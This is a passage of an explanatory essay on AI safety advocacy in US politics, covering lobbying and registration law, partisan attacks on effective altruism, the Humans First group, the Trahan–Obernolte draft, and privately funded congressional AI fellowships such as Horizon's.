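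ethanelasky names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators that such language might shut out, though not every condition would affect each of them. A developer could then meet its legal duty by hiring a weaker evaluator, and nobody could blame it for passing over a better one that lacked a licence. Even a voluntary federal standard might have this effect.

An advocate who read only a summary of the bill would probably learn that evaluators must be independent and miss the problem. The two conditions on staff and funding respond to a real concern. Someone who has just left a developer may hope to go back, and a donor with shares in one has a financial interest in the results. A narrower rule could bar an evaluator from assessing any company in which its staff or main funders hold a stake. A group funded by Coefficient Giving might then be unable to assess Anthropic but could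 still assess OpenAI.

### Lobbying and registration law

Advocates can also damage their credibility by breaking lobbying rules or not knowing them. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an organisation with its own staff must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying and employs at least one lobbyist. An employee counts as a lobbyist if she makes more than one lobbying contact and, over three months, spends at least 20% of her working time on lobbying (96 hours out of 480), including preparing for meetings. Unpaid volunteers are exempt. Registered organisations file quarterly reports that anyone can search, so an opponent can easily spot a missing registration.

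Charities whose donors can deduct their gifts from tax may lobby within limits, but some newcomers think they can't lobby at all and stay away from Congress unnecessarily. Most of these charities can choose a formula that allows them to spend 20% of their first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $1.5 million could spend $225,000 on lobbying, of which no more than a quarter, $56,250, could go towards urging the public to contact legislators. Nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can lobby without limit, but their donors get no deduction.

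The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 applies to people who try to influence American policy on behalf of a foreign principal, which can be a private organisation as well as a government. If a London research institute pays a consultant to lobby Senate aides, the consultant may have to register with the Justice Department. One exemption covers many people who represent private foreign organisations and have already registered as lobbyists. The consultant should get legal advice before the first meeting, because a senator who opposes AI rules could ask the department to investigate, and "foreign agent" is a damaging label even if the department finds nothing wrong.

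### What a prepared meeting contains

ethanelasky estimates that an AI researcher needs only several hours to learn what the bills do, decide what to ask for and meet a staffer. He suggests finding out whether the member sits on a relevant committee, asking the office for the person who handles technology, and bringing a memo of half a page to three pages. A visitor who lives in the district should mention it.

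A well-prepared visitor might use the meeting to oppose the for-profit condition for evaluators. He would start by telling the staffer where he works, who funds his employer and whether he is a registered lobbyist. His memo would give the bill's number, the clause he wants to change as it appears in the latest version, and a replacement sentence she could forward to the drafting lawyers. It would name two evaluators that the current wording excludes and estimate what the change would cost. It would also explain why some people prefer commercial evaluators.

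The advocate should ask the staffer when the committee expects to settle the text and who else she needs to hear from. If she asks something he can't answer, he should say so and send her the answer the next day. He should not tell anyone that the office supports him unless she has agreed to that. If he later finds an error in the memo, he should tell her before she repeats it to her boss, even if she hasn't written back.

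## How AI risk became tied to one party

An advocate who follows every procedure correctly can still lose one party's support in Congress if its staffers associate his cause with the other party. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a nonprofit offers the same incident-reporting rule to both parties, and only the White House accepts. The president announces the rule alongside his plans for schools and wages, and his opponent promises to repeal all of it. The nonprofit then hires people its staff already know, most of whom vote the same way, and a reporter finds an essay in which one of them argues for open borders. For its next campaign, the nonprofit works with labour unions, and Republican offices stop returning its calls. AI safety advocates have taken some version of each of these steps since 2023.

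### RAND and Biden's executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 directed NIST to develop safety standards and required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. RAND helped write the order. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, had worked together in Biden's White House, and Politico described both as well-known effective altruists, according to VentureBeat. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records that it gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion.

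Accounts of RAND's contribution differ. Politico reported that Alstott and his colleagues supplied substantial written drafts, especially for the fourth section. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

Some of the unease came from RAND's own staff. Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who had uncovered RAND's role and obtained a recording of employees raising concerns about its AI work. Some feared that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy. RAND said its funders don't influence its recommendations. Bordelon saw nothing very unusual in officials moving from the White House to a think tank, but he thought their connection to an ideological movement was a bigger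 issue.

Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election. He demanded a detailed account of RAND's role (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) and pointed out that the order had adopted all six recommendations that Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Alstott had made those recommendations publicly, in testimony about six weeks before the order.

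Cruz complained mainly about censorship. He claimed the order let the government decide "what content Americans can see and share", and he dismissed NIST's safety standards as "woke". He also objected to RAND's ties to AI companies, including Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic. He made at least one mistake, calling Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of those companies.

None of this had much to do with pandemics or loss of control, but Cruz had some basis for connecting AI risk to speech. Vice President Kamala Harris, who led Biden's work on AI, had mentioned disinformation when she spoke about AI's existential threats. In April 2024, RAND researchers had suggested that the government consider content moderation requirements. When advocates work through a president's order, opponents can attack any part of it, including parts that other people contributed, so someone who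 cared only about biological weapons now had to answer for the administration's views on social media.

### Was working with Biden enough?

Some advocates think Biden's executive order on AI alone turned Republicans against AI safety, because Republicans opposed whatever Biden supported. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which fits this explanation.

Biden's AI Safety Institute is an exception to the partisan divide over AI risk. The Trump administration renamed the institute but kept it. In May 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee, and the committee's senior Democrat urged the Commerce Department to give it a larger role in countering Chinese AI. A year later, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to codify it.

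Republicans also helped defeat a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the summer of 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill, according to Straight Arrow News. Many senators wanted to protect children or their own states' powers, so the vote is weaker evidence than it looks. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the ban would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. The vote still suggests that the party didn't reject AI regulation on principle.

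In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, asked him to require government approval of the most powerful models before release (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026), whereas Biden's order had required only reports. The White House was considering a similar requirement. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to the advocacy group Encode. Later that month, Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had played key roles in lobbying against an order.

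Republican opposition to AI safety advocates may also stem from lobbying by technology investors with access to Trump. These investors wanted as few rules as possible and would probably have opposed the advocates even if none had ties to Democrats. Republican voters are less hostile to concerns about AI. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

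Advocates' work with Biden probably made his executive order likely to be repealed and gave opponents an easy line of attack. It doesn't explain why Republicans disagreed among themselves. Advocates could hardly have ignored the administration in power, but they could have tried harder to find Republicans who would publicly endorse the same measures before Biden signed the order.

### The politics of effective altruists

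In the effective altruism movement's own 2024 survey, 70% of respondents leaned left, 4.5% leaned right, 11.9% were in the centre and 7.3% were libertarian. Two years earlier, *EA Survey 2022* had found 76.6% on the left and 2.9% on the right. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning respondents therefore fell from about 26 to 1 to about 16 to 1, but fewer people answered the second survey, and nobody knows how well either sample represents the movement.

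With numbers like these, an organisation can become politically one-sided without discriminating against anyone. If it hired ten of the 2024 respondents at random, there would be a 63% chance that none of them leaned right (0.955^10). It might then have no one who could warn that a phrase in its memo would annoy a Republican chief of staff.

Effective altruists also hold views unrelated to AI that matter to some legislators. A quarter of survey respondents in 2024 were vegan and another fifth were vegetarian, which might put off senators from cattle-producing states. Nolan and Forlini report that critics on social media have singled out members who support open borders.

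Opponents can treat even an obvious remedy, hiring Republicans, as further evidence that the movement is partisan. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, complained that the movement had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". Republican lobbyists who sincerely worry about AI would have trouble disproving this accusation.

### Humans First

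Humans First tried to keep AI risk from becoming tied to one party by recruiting from both at the start. Joe Allen, a writer who had worked on Bannon's *War Room* programme, discussed the idea for the group in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Zhang and a colleague incorporated the group in January 2026 and that the Center lent it money. Alex McCoy led its left wing, and Amy Kremer, a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement, led its right wing. Kremer had helped to organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack.

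About 75 people attended a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church in March 2026. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that half an hour into the meeting, Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, shared an article attacking the group as "a censorship power play". His post received more than 21 million views. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, called the article "troubling".

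The article was *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel in The Dossier. Astroturf is a campaign made to look like a spontaneous popular movement. Schachtel pointed out that employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated Humans First, that the Humans First website didn't mention them, and that the Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. He concluded that effective altruists had built Humans First to make conservatives accept censorship.

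Schachtel was right about the group's origins. An organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, told NBC News that the Center had incubated it and given it a loan. The censorship charge is much weaker, because the group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies. Allen denied that anyone had recruited him as a stooge and said he had worked on the subject for years. The Center replied that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better."

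A month after the meeting, Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer in charge. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the cross-party version "just wasn't going to work" because left and right organise and speak so differently. In Transformer's view, the attacks also played a significant part. Allen left because of the split, and McCoy left after helping to set up the left wing as a separate organisation.

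Kremer denied that Humans First was a front. "We have not taken any money from him," she said of Dustin Moskovitz. She added that he had given nothing to the Center for several years and that Humans First was independent by the time she joined. Nobody has shown that Moskovitz paid Humans First directly. But Kremer later told Transformer that Humans First hadn't yet repaid the Center's loan, and she wouldn't say how large it was. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so Transformer had no obvious reason to exaggerate the connection.

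The conservative relaunch didn't satisfy the group's critics. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien accused the group of posing as conservative while organising protests through a left-wing network. Nathan Leamer, who speaks for an industry-backed super PAC's advocacy arm, compared Kremer to the man who led the storming of the Bastille. These critics objected to the group both as secretly progressive and as too radical a version of Trump's own movement, so it is hard to imagine a version they would have accepted. The relaunch also caused concern on the left. Before a data centre protest in New Jersey that summer, progressives wrote to the local organiser about the group's conservative ties.

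Kremer's loyalty to Trump did not clearly win the group influence either. "There is no one in this group that has any access," a source familiar with the administration said (Axios, *AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). That October the group published an "America First" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, 2026). Export controls had also been a major policy of Biden's White House. Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had recruited there, helped restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Washington Examiner, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026).

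The founders' avoidable mistake was leaving the Center off the website. If the site had included two sentences about the incorporators and the loan, Schachtel would have had little to expose, though Sacks would probably still have attacked the group. Another organisation, Humans in Control, is still trying to build a grassroots movement across party lines.

### The attacks of September 2026

After AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Pentagon officials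 disagreed with the philosophy, but they also had a dispute with Anthropic from earlier that year. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a hoax".

The following week, a memo on effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work there. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and valued "shrimp over families", a reference to effective altruists who worry about the suffering of farmed shrimp. The memo covered abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried. It named Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network but didn't directly connect him to those other views.

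Some of the connections were real. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, and *Time* had found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But Amodei didn't found the movement, and a belief about shrimp is irrelevant to whether a model can escape its test environment. The memo relies mostly on guilt by association, and better-trained advocates couldn't have prevented it.

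Anthropic had already tried to distance itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother has repeatedly denied being a member, but the memo still named him. Republicans aren't the only people who dislike the movement. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

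A second hostile brief appeared days later, just before Amodei was due to have dinner with Trump. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reports that its unknown authors accused Amodei of "deep Democratic ties" and a long record of attacking the president. The dinner went ahead, according to *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (CBS News, 2026). Not all Republicans in Congress followed the administration, and in November seven helped announce the House's new AI safety caucus.

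### The dispute over the Trahan–Obernolte draft

AI safety advocates have also disagreed about which allies are worth having. In 2026 Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the Democrat and the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, presented a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and given the former AI Safety Institute more money. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

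Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht complains in *The Flood* that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and tied its limits on state laws to murders and school shootings.

Leicht blames the breadth of the coalition that advocates built to defeat the 2025 ban on state AI laws. Its members ranged from labour unions and child-safety groups to right-wing populists. Most of them would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on catastrophic risk, so the coalition could block a bad bill but couldn't easily accept a compromise. Leicht worries that legislators who care about catastrophic risk but dislike other technology regulation will now expect a scolding and an advertising campaign against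 them if they propose anything new. He would prefer many separate safety groups, so that each party and faction could hear the case from someone it trusts.

Leicht calls the coalition's reasons for its choice reasonable. Its members expected state laws and public concern to bring better offers later. They also doubted that Democrats could pass a technology law over the objections of unions and child-safety groups. They had already helped win a vote 99 to 1, which no narrow group of AI researchers could have done. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from union bodies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Bannon and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

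Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass, which weakens the claim that the coalition deprived advocates of a deal. Suppose the draft would have given them 60% of what they wanted and had a 5% chance of becoming law. By killing it, they gave up, on average, 3% of what they wanted. They would gain more than they lost if the fight raised their chance of later getting everything they wanted by more than three percentage points.

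That calculation leaves out the legislators who may now avoid the subject. This is what worries Leicht most, though nobody has counted them. The Democratic victory in November makes the decision to wait look better, because unions and child-safety groups will have more allies chairing committees. But a bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature, and Republicans who might support it may be deterred by what happened to Trahan.

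## Privately funded AI fellows in Washington

Congressional offices of both parties take on fellows paid by outside organisations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, runs the most contested AI fellowship. Its fellows aren't lobbyists, and some doubt that AI threatens humanity. But a donor who worries about that threat has helped pay for them, and since 2023 reporters and ethics watchdogs have asked whether fellows with such funding should be working on AI law.

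### From application to first job

Horizon looks for fellows who know a technology such as AI or biotechnology well, but it doesn't require policy experience, according to its call for applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The selection process includes written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Applications to start in 2027 were due by 30 August 2026.

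The successful candidates train part-time and online from January to March. The training lasts ten weeks, according to a Horizon Fellowship notice. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. In April and May they look for a host, which can be a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Fellows decide where to apply, Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and hosts decide whom to accept. Nearly all fellows find a host, and most get several offers.

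Horizon then pays the fellow while the host directs the work. Base pay is $78,000 a year for junior fellows, $130,000 for regular fellows and at least $190,000 for senior ones, who typically have 12 or more years of experience. Junior fellows stay for six months and can work only at think tanks. The others stay for a year and may renew. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

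### The ethics rules

House members may not accept private money or free labour for their official work. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and don't give special interests an undue advantage. The office must not assign a fellow any duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In one of the manual's examples, a scientist may spend a year with the Science Committee while a pharmaceutical company pays her salary, as long as she doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

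This rule is hard to enforce. The House has no formal power over people it doesn't employ, so the committee only recommends that offices get fellows to agree to behave creditably.

The Senate has stricter rules on paper. Fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021) requires the office to file a report on a fellow's outside pay when the fellow arrives, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves.

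Many offices and fellows ignored the paperwork. POGO checked 230 Senate placements from 2008 to 2018, listed in the alumni directory of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), and found both required forms for only 30% of them. The House collected no such forms. Even a complete Senate form names only the programme that pays the fellow, so a form listing Horizon would not identify Horizon's donors.

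### Why Congress relies on fellows

Before Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, committee leaders could ask the office to study anything from acid rain to lie detectors. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the studies. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer.

When Travis Moore was legislative director to Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, he had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill. He found nobody in Congress who could answer his technical questions, so he asked a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable", he told Politico. He later founded TechCongress, which has paid for technologists to work in Congress since 2016. Its 2026 cohort has 15 technologists, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

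Fellows also cost an office nothing, which matters because House offices lost about 3,000 staff between 1979 and 2015. As of October 2026, still no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*).

### Politico's investigation of October 2023

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had picked the three to help him lead on AI legislation. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other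 fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy and then set up on their own, and that Open Philanthropy took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He wouldn't say how much it had spent since. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, didn't answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

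Politico also described Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. The group had given OpenAI a grant in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Tim Stretton of POGO argued that fellows should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, thought that routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide its source.

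Zwetsloot replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon didn't select fellows for belief in long-term AI risk or steer them to particular offices. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy. That answers the suspicion that he wanted to get richer, although his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

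The host offices said they made their own decisions. Heinrich's fellow always worked under senior aides, according to his spokesperson, and Young's had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

One of the more damaging details in Politico's reporting involved RAND rather than Horizon's fellows. In April 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to several people in another donor's policy network, saying he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asking the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final. People in Washington circulate unfinished drafts all the time, but the request made it easier to believe that the whole network was secretive.

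The claims grew stronger as others repeated the story. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although Politico had found several of the placements on Horizon's public website.

### Industry money and a culture clash

Technology companies were paying for fellows too. On 3 December 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six new AI fellows from AAAS, which had been placing scientists in government for 50 years. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised Microsoft and OpenAI, had suggested the programme at a dinner that July and helped raise the money. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, and Horizon contributed $150,000. Heinrich and Rounds,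 who already had Horizon fellows, each received an AAAS fellow.

AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Stretton objected anyway, comparing the arrangement to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. Because he objected to this arrangement too, it is hard to dismiss his criticism of Horizon as hostility to AI safety.

Later that month, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* portrayed effective altruists in Washington as zealots in a city of incrementalists. Some of the complaints were gossip with no bearing on whether a fellow's memo was accurate. Critics called the movement a cult and described a shared house, polyamory, and a habit of going by three initials, as Sam Bankman-Fried did.

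The article also included complaints about the advocates' work. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, had heard that they were struggling because they asked for "huge things" when policymakers expect modest, concrete requests. An anonymous AI and biosecurity researcher said that frightening claims can impress a policymaker for two meetings, but that interest fades if the visitor never proposes anything to act on. Representative Ted Lieu wondered why the tech-funded groups that pressed him about catastrophe so rarely mentioned biased facial recognition. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction".

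These criticisms are of a movement, and the article doesn't show that any Horizon fellow behaved this way. Its evidence that the movement failed is also mixed. Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, mocked some of the movement's ideas but thought its first attempt at influence was "not a bad early effort". Several of the harshest critics stayed anonymous because they feared losing funding linked to effective altruists. Their anonymity makes their claims harder to check, but their fear suggests that their field had come to depend heavily on a few donors.

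### The Washington Examiner's report of 2025

Two years later, Horizon also drew criticism from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connected Horizon to limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

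In 2025, the Examiner counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon told the paper that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that host organisations entirely determine what fellows do. The split fits that description better than it fits a partisan project, since choosing offices by coin toss would produce a Republican lead at least this large about 30% of the time.

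### Are the fellows unqualified?

Few critics of the fellowships object to the fellows' inexperience. Stretton and Skaggs objected to who paid the fellows, and five of the six AAAS fellows had PhDs. Horizon's fellows are more likely to lack policy experience, and ten weeks of part-time training won't teach anyone how a particular committee chair negotiates. A new fellow could easily make the procedural mistakes that damage outside advocates' credibility. Unlike those advocates, though, a fellow has a supervisor who can correct a memo before anyone outside the office sees it.

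Some hosts have been pleased enough with their fellows to keep them on. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, hired its Horizon fellow full-time. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. It drew on interviews with fellows, who had reason to speak well of the programme, and said it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on their careers.

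Retention is also an imperfect test of ability. About two-thirds of TechCongress fellows want to stay in Congress but just under a third manage it, which Moore blames on tight budgets. A direct test would compare fellows' work with that of ordinary staff, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Do they push their funder's agenda?

The best documentary evidence for this charge is a page that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks", but it also said the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy wrote that fellows would help to draft legislation, so critics had reason to think that fellows might affect bills.

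Evidence that fellows changed a bill on a funder's behalf is much weaker. The Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on a law about chip manufacturing and science. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Zwetsloot said other fellows were studying Russian biotechnology, technology infrastructure in Africa, and how to audit AI tools for equity. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI. Akerlof and colleagues found that science fellows mostly used research to defend positions their offices already held, which also counts against the charge.

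Banks's bill could support either side, since his fellow may have suggested it or may have chosen his office because Banks already cared about Chinese technology. Many national security conservatives support export controls without prompting from effective altruists.

Most fellows in Horizon's matching process get several offers, so some offices that wanted a fellow must have gone without. To find out how much fellows change an office's work, researchers could compare the bills, letters and hearing questions from those offices with those from offices that got a fellow. If the two groups looked alike, that would be good evidence that fellows have little effect.

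A funder can still affect which problems congressional staff notice, without giving any instructions, by choosing which kinds of expert Congress gets for free. A fellow who has studied biological weapons will notice a gap in a biosecurity bill, and one who has studied hiring software will notice discrimination. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was worried about this when she told Politico that the focus on existential danger would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Her objection applies even if every fellow is independent, and it would also apply to a fellowship that paid only for experts in bias.

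### Does it look improper whatever they do?

This charge has the strongest support because the Senate rules that POGO describes forbid even the appearance of a conflict, so a fellow can't refute it by doing good work. In one of POGO's examples, the American Nuclear Society paid a fellow $60,000 while he worked on an energy bill that would probably have benefited its members. POGO did not accuse the society of manipulating the bill, but thought the arrangement appeared to break the rules.

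Horizon's arrangement may break these rules if they cover the interests of Horizon's donors as well as its own. Horizon pays the fellow and has no AI product to sell, but its largest known donor had invested in Anthropic, which a law on advanced AI would affect. If "benefit" also includes a donor getting a policy it believes in, hardly any foundation could pay for a fellow in the field it funds. The House manual's examples concern employers and programme sponsors, so they don't settle whether donors' interests count.

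The suspicion has lasted. In 2025 the Examiner reused remarks Stretton had made to Politico two years earlier, accusing the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress". But offices kept accepting fellows, including nine Republican ones, and Horizon was expanding by 2026, when it added its senior level. The articles clearly gave opponents something to quote, but Horizon doesn't seem to have lost access because of them.

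### Staff trips that the industry pays for

AI companies and their lobbyists have also reached staffers through free travel. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) uses House and Senate travel disclosures to trace a year of visits to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, where the staffers stayed at a five-star hotel. The Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit that a Democratic fundraising firm set up in December 2024, hosted the trips. Twelve of its 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists, at least six of them for AI companies.

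In May 2026 a nonprofit arm of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, flew a dozen staffers to Austin for three days with executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of Lieu and Foushee. Four days after they returned, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act. The association praised the draft, which would have barred states from passing new AI rules for three years.

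A 269-page draft is too long to write in four days, so most of the text must have existed before the flight. The timing is therefore probably not as bad as it looks. The trip could still have helped the companies when staff revised the draft.

A fellow works in an office all year and so has far more opportunity to influence it than the sponsor of a three-day trip. But the purpose of a trip is to let the sponsor talk to staff, whereas Horizon says it leaves the fellow's work to the office. Trips are also more visible. The House Ethics Committee reviewed and approved more than 3,000 requests for privately sponsored travel in 2019 and 2020, and reporters can look up who paid. According to POGO, the House had no comparable record of who was paying for a fellow.

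### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. POGO wants the House to adopt the Senate's forms, and both chambers to put them online. The forms would be more useful if they also named a programme's main donors. Horizon could publish each donor's share of its budget and each fellow's subject without waiting for Congress. POGO already posts a report for every fellow it sends to Congress, giving the stipend and the supervising office. Disclosure wouldn't satisfy Stretton, who objects to the conflict itself, but it would address Skaggs's suspicion that someone is hiding it.

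Recusal deals with the conflict directly. POGO's fellows agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and while they are in Congress they may talk to POGO only about matters such as pay. Horizon couldn't copy this rule in full, because an AI expert who had to avoid every subject its donors care about could do no AI work. A narrower rule might keep fellows away from provisions that would help or hurt one company more than its rivals, if a major donor has a stake in that company. A fellow could then work on a general incident-reporting rule but not on a licence that only Anthropic and a few others could obtain. The congressional office can apply such a rule only if it knows who the donors are.

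Mixed funding has been less helpful than it sounds. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which summarises tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave 39%. Another 47% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on other donors' money, so an outsider can't tell how many independent donors Horizon has. The AAAS programme got about two-thirds of its money from sources other than the five AI companies, but Politico's headline was still about tech giants.

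TechCongress now refuses corporate money and is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI, which better protects it against suspicion of industry influence. But Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another summary of filings, lists a $240,000 grant from Horizon to TechCongress, so a determined critic could connect even this programme to the same donors.

If Congress hired permanent staff instead, outside funders would not pay their salaries. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute notes that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. A regular Horizon fellow costs about $150,000 a year with stipends, so hiring one for each of the 535 voting members would cost roughly $80 million. Graves estimates that a new Office of Technology Assessment would cost closer to $100 million. Either sum is a tiny part of the federal budget, but voters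 tend to think Congress already has too many staff, and few members want to argue with them. Zwetsloot himself has said he hopes fellowships like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary.

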